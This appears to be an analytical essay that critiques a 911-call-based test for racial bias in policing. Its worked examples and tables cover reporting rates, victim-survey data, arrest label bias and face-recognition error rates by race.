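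The combined data cover more than 22 million calls and more than 400,000 stops, according to *The Police or the Public*, a summary from MIT IDSS, the institute that houses the project. New York contributes 87% of the calls and New Orleans 85% of the stops. A call in New Orleans was more than fifty times as likely to lead to a recorded stop as a call in New York, which suggests that the two cities' records cover different kinds of encounter. Han and colleagues say that their New York data cover pedestrian stops. Comparing the cities therefore mixes differences in conduct with differences in record-keeping.

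Their figures show what proportion of precincts had a significant gap in each direction, but not how large the gaps were. In New York the gaps must be small in absolute terms, because only about one call in a thousand led to any stop, let alone to force. They could still be large proportionally, and they can matter a great deal to the people involved. Seattle has five districts, so each makes up 20% of the total. Han and colleagues left out Seattle's white–Hispanic results for 2017, for 2019 and for arrests in 2015 because nothing was significant.

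The test also leaves out stops that did not follow a 911 call, because its causal graph allows police action only after a report. In New Orleans there were more than 215,000 such stops, 61% of the total. If officers there stop Black residents on slight suspicion while patrolling, those stops do not affect Δ. The gap in New Orleans therefore concerns only how police respond to calls, and any disparity in the stops officers initiate themselves could be in the opposite direction.

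### Why New Orleans points to callers only by elimination

For New York, Han and colleagues consider case 1 or case 2 likely, so they attribute the gap mainly to police treatment of the minority. For New Orleans, the same two cases would imply police bias against white people, which they call "not a likely scenario". They adopt case 3 instead and conclude that the gap likely comes from the public over-reporting minority members.

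Many readers will share their view of what is likely, but it does not come from the data. Each Δ is a single number that endless combinations of the three terms could produce. A positive gap in New Orleans could come from police bias against white people, from callers who report innocent minority members too readily, from callers who overlook minority offenders, from a failure of the missing link within a district, or from a mixture of these. Police bias against the minority might also be present but outweighed by the effect of the callers.

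Police might also put less effort into incidents in which both the suspect and the victim are Black. Black people who are reported would then face less police action, and Δ would be positive. Because the framework treats police action as a burden on the suspect, this neglect would count as a disadvantage for white people.

The conclusion about New York depends on a similar choice. A negative Δ could arise under case 3 if callers reported white people on weaker grounds than Black people. Suppose instead that New York callers resemble those Han and colleagues infer in New Orleans, with 60% of reported minority members and 40% of reported majority members innocent. The last term of the formula is then positive, so the police disparity must be larger than the gap. For instance, Δ is −0.04 if the police act against 10% of innocent people and 30% of offenders in the majority, and against 20% of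 innocent people and 35% of offenders in the minority. The police contribute −0.07 and the callers +0.03, so using case 1 or case 2 would understate how unequally the police act.

External evidence could narrow these possibilities. If a₁ − a₀ were known to be about 0.2, reporting alone could explain a gap of +0.04 only with a 20-point difference in ξ, and an auditor could judge whether callers are likely to differ that much. In New Orleans, where 6% of calls led to a stop, a₁ − a₀ is probably much smaller, so even a modest Δ might require an implausibly large difference in ξ. Han and colleagues could have made this calculation for a range of assumed values, but they infer the source of the gap directly from its sign.

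### Where the race of reported people comes from

To calculate q for each group, one has to know how many reported people belong to it. Stop records include the race of the person stopped. The call records that Han and colleagues used do not include the race of the person the call was about, so for the great majority of calls, which led to no stop, they had to estimate it. The preprint describes the method, which runs separately for each precinct:

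1. For each type of call, find the types of stop that such calls lead to.
2. Work out the racial mix of the people in those stops, counting only stops that followed a call.
3. Assume that all calls of that type have the same racial mix.
4. Add up the estimated number of people of each race across all call types.

Each stop that followed a call represents about 920 calls in New York, 44 in Seattle, and 16 in New Orleans.

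The method assumes part of what the test is meant to measure. Suppose a precinct has N calls of one type, which lead to S stops, and S_d of those stops involve group d. The method estimates that N × S_d/S of the calls were about group d. The group's estimated stop rate is S_d divided by this number, which is S/N. The estimated rate is therefore the same for every racial group, whatever the police did. This happens wherever each type of stop matches only one type of call. If a stop type matches several call types, the estimated rates need not be exactly equal, but the estimated racial mix of the calls still comes entirely from the stops.

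In a hypothetical example, a precinct receives 10,000 calls of one type, half about majority members and half about minority members. The police stop 250 people in each group for serious conduct that would lead them to stop anyone. They stop another 250 minority members for trivial conduct that they would ignore in majority members. Officers use force in 20% of the serious stops and 8% of the trivial ones, regardless of race.

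| | Majority | Minority |
|---|---|---|
| Actual calls | 5,000 | 5,000 |
| Stops | 250 | 500 |
| Stops with force | 50 | 70 |
| Actual stop rate | 5% | 10% |
| Actual rate of force per reported person | 1.0% | 1.4% |
| Estimated calls | 3,333 | 6,667 |
| Estimated stop rate | 7.5% | 7.5% |
| Estimated rate of force per reported person | 1.5% | 1.05% |

In the example, callers phone equally often about both groups, and only the police treat the groups differently. The true Δ is −0.4 percentage points because the police use force against more reported minority members, but the estimated Δ is +0.45 points, which looks like bias against the majority. An analyst who considered that unlikely would turn to case 3 and blame callers. The estimates would seem to support this, since two-thirds of the calls appear to concern the minority.

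This shows that discriminatory stops alone could produce a positive gap under this method, though not that anything similar happened in New Orleans. That is the city where Han and colleagues ruled out police bias against white people and attributed the gap to callers. Their check with smaller areas, census block groups, does not help if it uses the same method to determine the race of reported people.

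Han and colleagues acknowledge that their way of inferring race is "clearly not yet perfect". They point out that it allows calls that lead to stops to have a different overall racial mix from calls that do not, because the two sets contain different types of call. Δ for a whole precinct can therefore also reflect which types of call concern which group. They also note that the assumption could fail if call takers respond more readily when a caller mentions a suspect of a certain race. To address this, they propose collecting recordings and transcripts of 911 calls, which would often contain the caller's description of the suspect's race.

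Their confidence intervals do not account for this source of error, because the formula treats the estimated number of reported people in each group as if it were a count. The intervals are narrow because there are 19.5 million calls, but a larger sample would not remove the uncertainty about how many calls concern each race.

Within a call type, the estimated stop rates are equal, so Δ is the stop rate multiplied by the gap in police action among stopped people. Han and colleagues describe Δ as the gap for people who are "reported and stopped", although their formula conditions only on the report. With race estimated in this way, their description is close to what they computed. They intended their test to improve on comparisons among stopped people, which had been disputed earlier.

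### The dispute over recorded encounters

Many studies of police bias compare how officers treat people of different races after stopping them. Fryer (2019), for example, found racial bias in force short of shootings but none in lethal encounters. Knox, Lowe and Mummolo (2020), in *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing*, argued that such comparisons go wrong if race affects who gets stopped, even if the analyst controls for every difference between the groups before the encounter.

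They sort encounters into four kinds, by whether an officer would stop civilians of both races, only a minority civilian, only a white civilian, or neither. An officer would stop anyone for an assault, for example, but only a minority civilian for jaywalking. There may be a few encounters in which the officer would stop only a white civilian. Stop records therefore include white civilians mainly for serious conduct, but minority civilians for both serious and trivial conduct. Stops of minority civilians are then milder on average, so officers have less reason to use force in them.

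The precinct in the table above is an example of this process. Officers used force in 20% of stops of majority members and 14% of stops of minority members, although the minority faced more force overall. Knox and colleagues say the process can hide bias against minorities and even make officers appear biased against white people. This can happen whether officers discriminate out of hostility or because they use race as a statistical guide.

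Knox and colleagues reanalysed the New York stop records from 2003 to 2013 that Fryer had used. A conventional analysis, which assumes that race did not affect who was stopped, suggested that officers had handcuffed 10,000 Black and Hispanic civilians because of racial bias. Knox and colleagues estimated about 56,000. They also estimated that 39% of the force used against Black and Hispanic civilians was discriminatory, compared with 10% in the conventional analysis. Their estimates depend on a figure, taken from earlier research, for how many stops of minority civilians were discriminatory, and they warn that some of their remaining assumptions are hard to verify.

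The records don't include the number of people whom officers saw and did not stop, but the outcomes for these people are known. *Administrative Records Mask Racially Biased Policing* notes that the level of force against someone the police did not stop is zero by definition, and *Post-treatment problems* (2025) uses the same fact to classify a stop as a "necessary condition" for the outcome. An outside count of encounters would therefore be very valuable, and 911 calls look like a promising source of one.

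Gaebler, Cai and colleagues (2020), in *A Causal Framework for Observational Studies of Discrimination*, defend the use of recorded cases by asking a narrower question. They imagine a police officer who decides whom to arrest and a prosecutor who then reads the file and decides whether to press charges. The arrest happens after the officer has perceived the person's race but before the prosecutor has. The arrested people are therefore the starting population for the prosecutor's decision, and the question is whether changing the race in the file would change the charge. The answer measures only the prosecutor's discrimination, and the officer's discrimination does not bias it.

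To estimate this effect from records, Gaebler and colleagues need a condition they call subset ignorability. Among arrested people with the same recorded facts, the race the prosecutor perceives must be independent of what the prosecutor would decide if they perceived the person as being of either race. If the analyst can see everything the prosecutor saw, the condition holds even when arrests were discriminatory. In their simulation, an analyst who had the officer's report, the criminal history and the recorded race could estimate the prosecutor's bias accurately, but one without the officer's report could not. They conclude that the real danger is the familiar problem of omitting a relevant variable.

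That August, Knox, Lowe and Mummolo replied with *Can Racial Bias in Policing Be Credibly Estimated* (2020), which analysed subset ignorability for stops and force. They proved that, even if civilians of each race were randomly assigned to encounters, the condition would hold only if the different kinds of stop balanced exactly. If officers never stop someone only for being white, they must be as likely to use force against jaywalkers as against people committing assault. In the precinct example, the 8% rate of force in trivial stops would have to equal the 20% rate in serious ones. When the groups also differ before the encounter, the bias from selection must cancel the bias from omitted variables. They consider such cancellations too unlikely to assume.

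They also say that the simulation succeeds because no unrecorded factor in it, such as an officer's suspicion, influences both decisions. They concede that their first paper was imprecise in calling some assumptions "necessary", since an analyst can always make different ones, but they maintain that the alternatives are not believable in policing.

The disagreement is smaller than its tone suggests, because the two sides have different decisions in mind. A prosecutor works from a file that an analyst can also obtain. An officer on the street responds to gestures, tone and timing that no record captures, and decides both whether to stop someone and whether to use force. According to Knox and colleagues, the first version of the rival paper claimed that its formal results held whether there was one decision-maker or two. The later version acknowledges that it is challenging to measure discrimination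 by a single decision-maker, and specifically in police use of force. *Causal inference and racial bias in policing* (2024) adds that the narrower question leaves out discrimination in the decision to stop, which is a large part of what people want to know.

Gaebler and colleagues reply to this last point that every analysis has to start somewhere and leaves out whatever happened earlier. An analysis that starts when an officer sees someone leaves out the decision to patrol that neighbourhood, which may have depended on its racial make-up. Knox and colleagues accept this limit for their own work, which holds the location of the encounter fixed. Han and colleagues start earlier than both, with incidents that someone might report, but they too have to leave out how an incident came to demand police attention.

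### Does adding guilt settle the dispute?

Han and colleagues think the dispute arose mainly because neither side included offence status in its model. If reports take the place of the stops in the earlier work, their Δ matches the quantity that Gaebler and colleagues estimate. Han and colleagues say they do not need to assume subset ignorability separately, because the missing link justifies it.

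The missing link alone does not ensure that Δ measures the effect of race on police action. In the first worked example above, the two groups could have equal base rates, yet Δ is +0.04 even though the police treat both groups identically. Δ measures that effect only if reported members of both groups are equally likely to be offenders, which the lemma guarantees if reporting parity also holds. The lemma therefore gives the condition Gaebler and colleagues need, provided that callers are even-handed and nothing else unrecorded influences the police. If callers are not even-handed, Δ mixes the effects of both stages.

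Han and colleagues say that they condition on reports only to infer whether some parity has failed, and that they do not treat equality of q as their definition of fairness. This use of the test avoids the objection of Knox and colleagues, as long as the race of reported people is known. Han and colleagues go further when they attribute the New York gap to the police, because that claim requires Δ to measure the effect of race on police action.

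A yes-or-no record of guilt can also hide the kind of difference that Knox and colleagues describe. Suppose callers report innocent majority members only for alarming behaviour, such as shouting at passers-by, and the police act in 15% of those cases. Half the reports of innocent minority members are for alarming behaviour and half are for standing around, and the police act in 5% of the cases of standing around. The police apply the same standards to everyone, but a₀ is 0.15 for the majority and 0.10 for the minority. The test would detect a gap, and case 1 would attribute it to police bias against innocent majority members. The gap comes from how callers choose whom to report, even if ξ is the same for both groups. To avoid this error, context would have to include the behaviour that prompted the call, which a precinct does not capture.

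Knox and Mummolo (2020), in *Toward a General Causal Framework for the Study of Racial Bias*, propose a way to fix the underlying shortage of data. They want researchers to count, by race, every occasion on which an officer sees a civilian. Hundreds or thousands of these can occur in a single shift, and most leave no record. These counts would supply the missing denominator for stop rates. Calls to 911 provide such a count for the reporting stage, but only if the race of the person reported comes from the calls themselves.

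Another approach is to ask how wrong the assumptions would have to be to overturn a finding. Leavitt and Bowers (2026) do this in *Sequential Sensitivity Analysis for Multiple Assumptions*, using the same New York stop records from 2003 to 2013. They first relax the assumption that officers do not discriminate in whom they stop, then the assumption that every encounter within a patrol context is equally likely to involve a minority civilian. They find a substantial racial disparity in force under plausible levels of discrimination in stops. But modest departures from the second assumption are enough to undermine the conclusion that discrimination caused the disparity, and census figures suggest that departures of this size are possible. Han and colleagues' test has no such analysis, although it also rests on assumptions about whom the police meet, which depends on callers and circumstances.

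## What data can show about reporting rates

Emergency-call records cannot establish reporting parity, however many there are. The true-report rate t is the fraction of offenders who are reported, and the false-report rate f is the fraction of innocent people who are reported. Call records don't contain the total number of offenders or of innocent people. They leave out every incident that nobody reported, and they don't show whether the person reported was guilty. Han and colleagues concede that it may never be possible to definitively confirm or reject parity in reporting, because nobody ever fully knows who is guilty. Victim surveys can still help narrow the possible values of t, and calls that police find baseless can help narrow those of f.

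### Three unknowns and two equations

Call records give the number of reports. To calculate a selection rate s, an auditor also needs the number of incidents, including unreported ones, which nobody counts. Dividing reports by the number of residents instead gives calls per resident, which depends on how often incidents occur as well as how often callers report them.

Suppose, generously, that an auditor knows s and also knows the hit rate v, because investigators have established the truth about every report. The definitions of the rates then give two equations:

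pt = sv

(1 − p)f = s(1 − v)

The left-hand sides contain three unknowns. In the running example, s = 0.18 and v = 0.556, so the right-hand sides are 0.10 and 0.08. Every row of this table satisfies both equations.

| Base rate (p) | True-report rate (t) | False-report rate (f) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.089 |
| 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 |
| 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.133 |
| 0.556 | 0.18 | 0.180 |
| 0.80 | 0.125 | 0.400 |

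In the fourth row callers report people at random, and in the fifth they report innocent people more often than offenders. If we assume that callers do better than chance, the base rate must be lower than the hit rate, which rules out both rows. But t could still be anything from just above 0.18 to 1.

One more number for each group would determine p and f. For example, if a survey showed that callers report half of a group's offenders, p would be 0.10/0.5 = 0.2, and f could then be calculated.

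### One gap, several explanations

Suppose callers report 18% of the first group's incidents and 22% of the second's. The table shows three ways the second group's higher rate could arise.

| | First group | Second group: more offenders | Second group: more false reports | Second group: more accurate callers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base rate (p) | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| True-report rate (t) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
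| False-report rate (f) | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0875 |
| Selection rate (s) | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| Hit rate (v) | 0.556 | 0.682 | 0.455 | 0.682 |

Two of these explanations, more offenders and more accurate callers, come from the earlier example of unrecorded job loss. Reporting parity holds only if the second group has more offenders.

Hit rates would identify the case of more false reports, because in that case 100 of every 220 reports about the second group are correct, compared with 150 in the other two. Establishing the truth about 100 randomly chosen reports about that group would be enough, since the sampling error would be about five percentage points and the hit rates differ by 23.

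Even investigating every report would not distinguish the other two cases, because investigations reveal only the product pt, which is 0.10 for the first group and 0.15 for the second. An auditor has to assume either equal base rates, as Han and colleagues do, or equal true-report rates, which would mean that offenders are 1.5 times as common in the second group.

### Assuming equal reporting to infer unequal harm

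Researchers who study complaints often take the second route. *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence* (Dai, Gradu and colleagues, 2025) presents a test for whether a system harms some groups more often than others, using databases of reported bad experiences, such as unfair loan decisions or vaccine side effects. The test flags a group if its share of the reports is more than β times its share of everyone who dealt with the system. The ratio of the two shares equals the group's selection rate divided by the average selection rate.

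The incidence rate IR, meaning the share of a group that suffers the harm, plays the part of the base rate p. Dai and colleagues divide the reporting rates by the average selection rate r, so that γTR = t/r and γFR = f/r. If t and f are the same in every group and the test flags group G, then some other group G′ must satisfy

IR(G) − IR(G′) ≥ (β − 1) / (γTR − γFR)

The bound comes from the selection identity. Each group's ratio of shares equals γFR + IR × (γTR − γFR), and these ratios average to one across the population. If one group's ratio is above β, another's must be below one.

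Suppose the two groups in the table are equally large, so that r is 0.20 and the second group's ratio is 1.1. With t = 0.5 and f = 0.1, γTR is 2.5 and γFR is 0.5. The bound is then 0.1/2, or five percentage points. If the second group has more offenders, the bound is correct but below the true gap of ten points. If callers instead make more false reports about the second group, the base rates are equal and the bound is wrong, because it assumes equal reporting rates.

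Dai and colleagues also give a version that allows reporting rates to differ across groups. They define a group's report-to-incidence ratio as the number of reports divided by the number of people harmed. If this ratio is at most b times the population's, and the group's share of reports is at least β times its share of the population, then its risk of harm is at least β/b times the average. For example, if a group's ratio is at most 1.25 times the population's and its share of reports is 1.75 times its share of the population, its risk is at least 1.4 times the average.

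This version handles the false reports correctly if b is right. The second group has 220 reports for every 200 offences, and the two groups together have 400 for every 400, so b is 1.1 and the bound is 1.1/1.1 = 1, which indicates no disparity. But nobody can calculate b from the reports alone. Dai and colleagues say the reporting rates are "not directly estimable from reporting data".

They also state a simpler bound for the case without false reports, IR(G) − IR(G′) ≥ β − 1, but it is too strong. Suppose base rates are 20% and 30% in two equally large groups, and callers report half of the offenders and no innocent people. The second group's ratio is 1.2, so a test with β = 1.15 would flag it. The simpler bound implies a gap of at least 15 points, but the actual gap is 10. The general formula correctly gives a lower bound of 3.75 points.

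Dai and colleagues tested their method on vaccine reports and mortgage decisions, where earlier research had found that some groups fared worse. The method identified those groups from a fraction of the data. In both settings, the number of people who dealt with the system is known, but an auditor of 911 calls has no equivalent list of everyone whose conduct might have prompted a call.

### Victim surveys and the true-report rate

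The best evidence on t comes from surveys of victims. Each year, interviewers for the US Bureau of Justice Statistics' National Crime Victimization Survey ask a national sample of people aged 12 or older about crimes they have suffered, including those the police never heard about. Victims of violence also report the offender's perceived race and whether the police learned of the crime.

Beck (2021), in *Race and Ethnicity of Violent Crime Offenders and Arrestees, 2018*, used interviews from 151,055 households to estimate the racial mix of offenders in all nonfatal violent crimes and in those reported to the police. Dividing a group's share of offenders in the reported crimes by its share in all the crimes gives its true-report rate relative to the average. The ratio of shares in Dai and colleagues' test relies on the same reasoning.

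| Offender's race, as the victim perceived it | Share of all violent offenders | Share of offenders in reported incidents | True-report rate relative to average |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 52.2% | 48.3% | 0.93 |
| Black | 28.9% | 34.9% | 1.21 |
| Hispanic | 14.2% | 12.6% | 0.89 |

On these figures, offenders whom victims perceived as Black were about 1.3 times as likely as white offenders to be involved in an incident that the police heard about. The ratio is 1.28 for rape, robbery and aggravated assault alone. Beck tests each set of shares against arrests but does not test the two against each other, so sampling error could account for part of the difference.

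If the ratio of 1.3 is right, equal t does not hold for the country as a whole. This does not show that victims respond to an offender's race, because the offences differ too. Beck's figures imply that about 56% of Black offenders, but 38% of white offenders, took part in a crime more serious than simple assault. *Criminal Victimization, 2024* (Tapp and Coen, 2025) gives the share reported as 60% for the more serious crimes and 40% for simple assault. If those rates applied to offenders of every race, the difference in offences would make a Black offender only about 1.07 times as likely to be reported as a white offender, so most of the gap would remain.

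Dividing offences more finely might explain more. Victims perceived 51% of robbery offenders and 22% of offenders in rape and sexual assault as Black, and in 2024 the police learned of 73% of robberies and 24% of rapes and sexual assaults. But reporting rates for single crimes are unstable, since in 2023 they were 42% for robbery and 46% for rape and sexual assault.

Beck also counts offenders rather than incidents. Black people made up 43% of offenders in incidents with several attackers and 22% in incidents with one. If group attacks are more likely to lead to a call, this difference raises t for Black offenders, whatever the victim thinks about race.

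Reporting rates also depend on who the victims are. In 2024, about 63% of violent incidents with a Black victim who could describe the offender's race involved a Black offender. If Black victims are more likely to call the police, regardless of who attacked them, that will raise the reporting rate for Black offenders. According to Tapp and Coen, the police learned of 56% of violent crimes against Black victims and 42% of those against white victims in 2023. In 2024, the figures were 51% and 48%.

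Han and colleagues' definition holds context fixed, and context could include the type of offence and perhaps the victim. Testing parity within such contexts would mean dividing the survey's violent incidents by city, offence, number of attackers and victim, which would leave few interviews in each category. The published shares are national, so they can't show whether callers in a particular precinct report offenders of different races at the same rate.

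Even a rough value for the ratio of true-report rates would help interpret call records. In the earlier example, pt was 0.10 for the first group and 0.15 for the second. If t is 0.5 for the first group and 1.3 times as high for the second, the base rates are 20% and 23%, so most of the difference in correct reports would come from differences in reporting rather than offending. This calculation assumes that a national ratio holds in a single precinct, where it could be quite different.

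### What the survey misses

Victims could not describe the offender's race in 14% of violent incidents in 2018 and 19% in 2024. The share in 2018 was 12% for white victims, 18% for Black victims and 25% for Asian victims. Beck leaves these incidents out, so his ratios are accurate only if the offenders in them resemble the others.

Lohr (2025), in *Interpreting the 2024 National Violent Crime Statistics*, notes that about 49% of the people selected for the 2024 survey answered it, and that the published confidence intervals do not account for nonresponse bias or measurement error. The intervals were already wider than usual because the Bureau gave half the sample a new questionnaire and based its main report on the other half.

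The old questionnaire led to an estimate of 6.7 million violent victimizations in 2024. Truman and Tapp (2026), in *Preliminary Victimization Estimates from the NCVS, 2025*, give 8.2 million for the same year from the new questionnaire, 23% more, and warn that the two sets of estimates are not comparable. Since t is the reported share of all offences, it depends on how many offences the interviewers uncover. The old questionnaire implies that the police learned of about 3.2 million violent victimizations. If they learned of none of the additional 1.5 million, the reported share would fall from 48% to 39%.

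Truman and Tapp give victimization rates for 2025 but not the share of victimizations reported to the police, so the latest reporting figures are from 2024. Their survey had interviews from 53% of eligible households and 78% of the people in those households. It had no interviews for October and November, when federal funding lapsed.

Someone who did not report a crime to the police may not mention it to an interviewer either. Suppose callers report half of the offenders in both groups, and victims tell interviewers about every reported offence. They also mention 90% of the unreported offences by the first group but only 60% of those by the second, perhaps because more of the offenders in the second group are relatives. The survey estimate of t would then be 0.5/0.95 = 53% for the first group and 0.5/0.8 = 63% for the second, although the true rate is 50% in both.

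The survey omits homicides, because the victim cannot answer, and offences such as drug dealing, which have no victim to interview. It also gives no information about f, because it does not include innocent people whom somebody suspected.

### Baseless calls and the false-report rate

Measuring f directly would require knowing how many innocent people callers noticed and chose not to report. No one records this, so researchers use the outcomes of calls. Ananthakrishnan, Hasan and Kumar (2025), in *Gentrification and Racial Distrust in Communities*, assembled more than 39 million 911 calls made in 14 US cities between 2011 and 2020. They studied calls about "suspicious" behaviour, often by neighbours, and measured the proportion that turned out to be "unfounded".

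This proportion rose as more non-Black residents moved into neighbourhoods that historically had many Black residents. The relationship was stronger in gentrifying neighbourhoods and in those where public spaces bring residents into contact. It was weaker where Black people held leadership positions and where there was public support for Black citizens.

The proportion of unfounded calls corresponds to 1 − v, the share of reports that concern innocent people, and it can rise while f stays the same. Suppose callers in a neighbourhood report half of the offenders and a tenth of the innocent people. If the base rate is 20%, then 44% of the reports concern innocent people. If richer residents arrive and the base rate falls to 12%, this share rises to 59%, although callers behave as before. It would also reach 59% if the base rate stayed at 20% and f rose from 10% to 18%.

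However, a fall in crime would not obviously have a larger effect where neighbours share public spaces, or a smaller one where Black people hold leadership positions. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues found both patterns, which fit better with the explanation that new residents mistrust their neighbours.

The comparison is between neighbourhoods with different mixes of residents, not between the races of the people reported, so it bears on reporting parity only indirectly. If most of the people reported in the additional unfounded calls were Black, and the number of innocent white people reported did not change, f would have risen for one group only. To show this, a researcher would need the race of the person reported in each call and an estimate of how many innocent people of each race callers could have noticed.

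### How call-takers describe a report

Han and colleagues treat a report as something that either happens or doesn't, but a report also reaches the police with a label that someone chose. In Columbus, Ohio, a call-taker assigns each call one of nearly 130 codes, and the code largely determines the response. For a "person with a gun", the rules require at least two officers, one trained with a shotgun or rifle, plus a helicopter and a sergeant. For a suicide attempt, they require two officers, one with crisis training.

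*Coding Bias* (Pandey, 2024) tests whether the choice of code depends on the race of the person involved. The data include 5.4 million calls from 2015 to 2023, but the analysis covers only calls that might involve a gun. A language model converted the call-takers' written summaries into numbers, and an algorithm grouped similar summaries into 275 clusters. Pandey then compared calls about white and non-white people (non-white here includes Hispanic people) within the same cluster and police precinct.

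| Type of call | Code | Increase for non-white people | Relative to the rate for white people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Domestic conflict | Person with a gun | 9.6 points | 33.8% |
| Behavioural health crisis | Person with a gun | 6.2 points | 29.1% |
| Other calls | Person with a gun | 1.5 points | 3.7% |
| Other calls | Shooting | 0.4 points | 18.2% |

The comparison depends on summaries written by the call-takers. If they describe the same facts in more alarming words when the person is not white, the two calls end up in different clusters, and the comparison misses part of the bias. If the summaries leave out a detail the call-taker heard, such as a threat to shoot, a difference that comes from the facts could look like an effect of race. The results also come from a single city.

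A call-taker's choice of a more serious code doesn't change t or f, because the report has already been made. In Han and colleagues' framework, the effect would appear as a difference in police action. If the choice of code depends on race, it would also affect their results for New York and New Orleans, because they infer the racial mix of reported people from the type of call.

### Arrests and "founded" codes in place of guilt

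Auditors cannot observe guilt, so they calculate hit rates from a substitute, such as an arrest or an officer's note that a call was "founded" (had some basis). Suppose callers make 180 reports about each of two groups, and 100 of the reports in each concern an offender. The hit rate is 0.556 for both. If the police record 90 of the 100 offences in the first group and 60 of the 100 in the second, the recorded hit rates are 0.50 and 0.33, and callers seem much less accurate about the second group.

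Favier and colleagues give a general formula for errors of this kind, which they call label bias. Let d be the probability that the records show an offender as an offender, and e the probability that they show an innocent person as one. If both depend only on the group, the recorded hit rate v′ is a linear function of the true one:

v′ = e + (d − e)v

This identity has the same form as the one for the selection rate, with recording in place of reporting. An auditor who sees the recorded hit rate v′ likewise cannot recover the true hit rate v without knowing d and e for each group. Recording errors can also hide a real difference between groups. If the true hit rates are 0.50 and 0.75, and the police record 90% of offences in the first group and 60% in the second but never record an innocent person as an offender, both groups have a recorded hit rate of 0.45.

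If d is larger than e and both are the same in every precinct, a group's recorded hit rate is higher wherever its true hit rate is higher. In that case, an auditor could still rank precincts by how accurately callers report members of one group, but could not compare the accuracy of reports about two groups.

Arrests cause a worse problem for t and f. People who are not reported are rarely arrested, so nearly all recorded offenders were reported. The table shows what an auditor would calculate for two identical groups of 1,000 incidents if the police arrested only reported offenders, 90% of them in the first group and 60% in the second.

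| | Truth, both groups | First group, from arrests | Second group, from arrests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 200 | 90 | 60 |
| Base rate (p) | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.06 |
| True-report rate (t) | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| False-report rate (f) | 0.10 | 0.099 | 0.128 |
| Selection rate (s) | 0.18 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Hit rate (v) | 0.556 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The arrest data make it look as if callers report every offender in both groups, and would do so even if callers overlooked most of one group's offenders. The data also make it look as if callers report innocent members of the second group more often, when the only difference is in how many offenders the police arrest.

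There is some evidence that arrests depend on race in this way. In Pandey's data, officers who responded to comparable domestic conflicts that might involve a gun were 1.5 percentage points more likely to make an arrest when the person was not white, a relative increase of 13.8%. The difference was no longer statistically significant after accounting for the call-takers' decisions, which suggests that the codes contribute to it. Pandey does not present this as a causal result. An auditor who used arrests to measure guilt would conclude that calls about non-white people were more often justified.

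"Founded" codes depend on what officers find when they arrive. Columbus police aim to send officers to the most urgent calls at once, but fourth-priority calls can wait an hour, and fifth-priority calls can wait until the end of the shift. A man who really was trying car doors may have left by then, and the officer may record that the call had no basis. If calls about one group, or from one neighbourhood, tend to get a lower priority, more of the accurate ones will be recorded as unfounded.

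Beck's survey figures allow a rough national check on arrests. White people made up 48.3% of the offenders in violent incidents reported to the police in 2018 and 45.9% of people arrested for violent crimes. For Black people the figures were 34.9% and 33.0%. For both groups the share of arrests is about 0.95 times the share of reported offenders, so the police seem to have made about as many arrests per reported offender in one group as in the other. For Hispanic people the shares were 12.6% and 17.6%, a ratio of 1.4. The police may have arrested Hispanic offenders more readily, but victims may also have failed to recognise some of them as Hispanic. Victims could not tell whether the offender was Hispanic in 9% of incidents with one offender and 12% of those with several.

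## When the reporter is an automated system

Han and colleagues describe a scenario of AI-based policing in which almost everyone reported is an offender. It covers gunshot detectors and camera systems that recognise wanted people. They add that police use of AI needs caution and heavy monitoring. Even with accurate software, most reports can be wrong if offenders are rare among the people it scans.

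### Rare offences

Suppose one in 1,000 people passing a camera is an offender, and the system reports 90% of offenders and 1% of innocent people. The table gives the results for 100,000 people, and for a second group in which the system reports 2% of innocent people.

| | f = 0.01 | f = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| Offenders | 100 | 100 |
| Reported offenders | 90 | 90 |
| Reported innocent people | 999 | 1,998 |
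| Selection rate | 1.09% | 2.09% |
| Hit rate | 8.3% | 4.3% |

More than nine in ten alerts concern innocent people, even though the system correctly clears 99% of innocent people. Raising the false positive rate f by one percentage point nearly doubles the selection rate and halves the hit rate.

These figures are closer to Han and colleagues' airport scenario than to their AI scenario, so a gap in police action would mostly reflect how officers treat innocent people. Their test would also show little difference between the two groups. If officers act against 10% of reported innocent people and 30% of reported offenders in both groups, they act against 11.7% of all reported people in the first group and 10.9% in the second, but against about 100 innocent people in the first and 200 in the second.

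With these values of p and t, the hit rate reaches 90% only if f is about 1 in 10,000. Some systems do better. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology research office, 2,067 of 2,077 live face recognition alerts by London's Metropolitan Police in 2024–25 were correct, a hit rate of 99.5%, and the false-positive rate was 0.0003%. This hit rate fits Han and colleagues' assumption. However, a correct alert means that the person was on the police watchlist, which can include missing people and people under court orders as well as suspects. The alerts led to only 962 arrests.

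### Choosing a threshold

Face recognition software scores how similar two faces are and reports a match if the score reaches a threshold. Raising the threshold lowers both t and f. Testers who recruit volunteers know whose photographs are on the list, so they can count both kinds of error, which nobody can do for human callers. In these tests, t is the share of listed people whom the software matches correctly, and f is the share of unlisted people whom it matches to someone else.

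*Facial Recognition Technologies* (National Physical Laboratory, 2025) reports a test of the algorithm that British police use to search the Police National Database for people in crime footage. The laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, used photographs of 401 volunteers, mostly actors and extras and some police cadets. It ran 3,513 searches with the volunteer's photograph in the database and 3,914 without it. The database also held about 180,000 police custody photographs, split evenly by sex and among Asian, Black and white people.

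| Threshold | t, Asian | t, Black | t, white | f, Asian | f, Black | f, white |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 97.9% | 86.9% | 91.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.85 | 99.2% | 96.8% | 96.9% | 0.2% | 0.6% | 0.0% |
| 0.80 | 99.4% | 99.2% | 98.7% | 4.0% | 5.5% | 0.04% |
| 0.75 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 99.1% | 18.6% | 23.7% | 2.4% |

No threshold in the table gives reporting parity. At 0.80 the values of t are almost equal, but f is more than a hundred times as high for Black people as for white people. Among Black people, f is 9.9% for women and 0.4% for men. At 0.90 there are no false matches, but t differs by 11 points between Asian and Black people.

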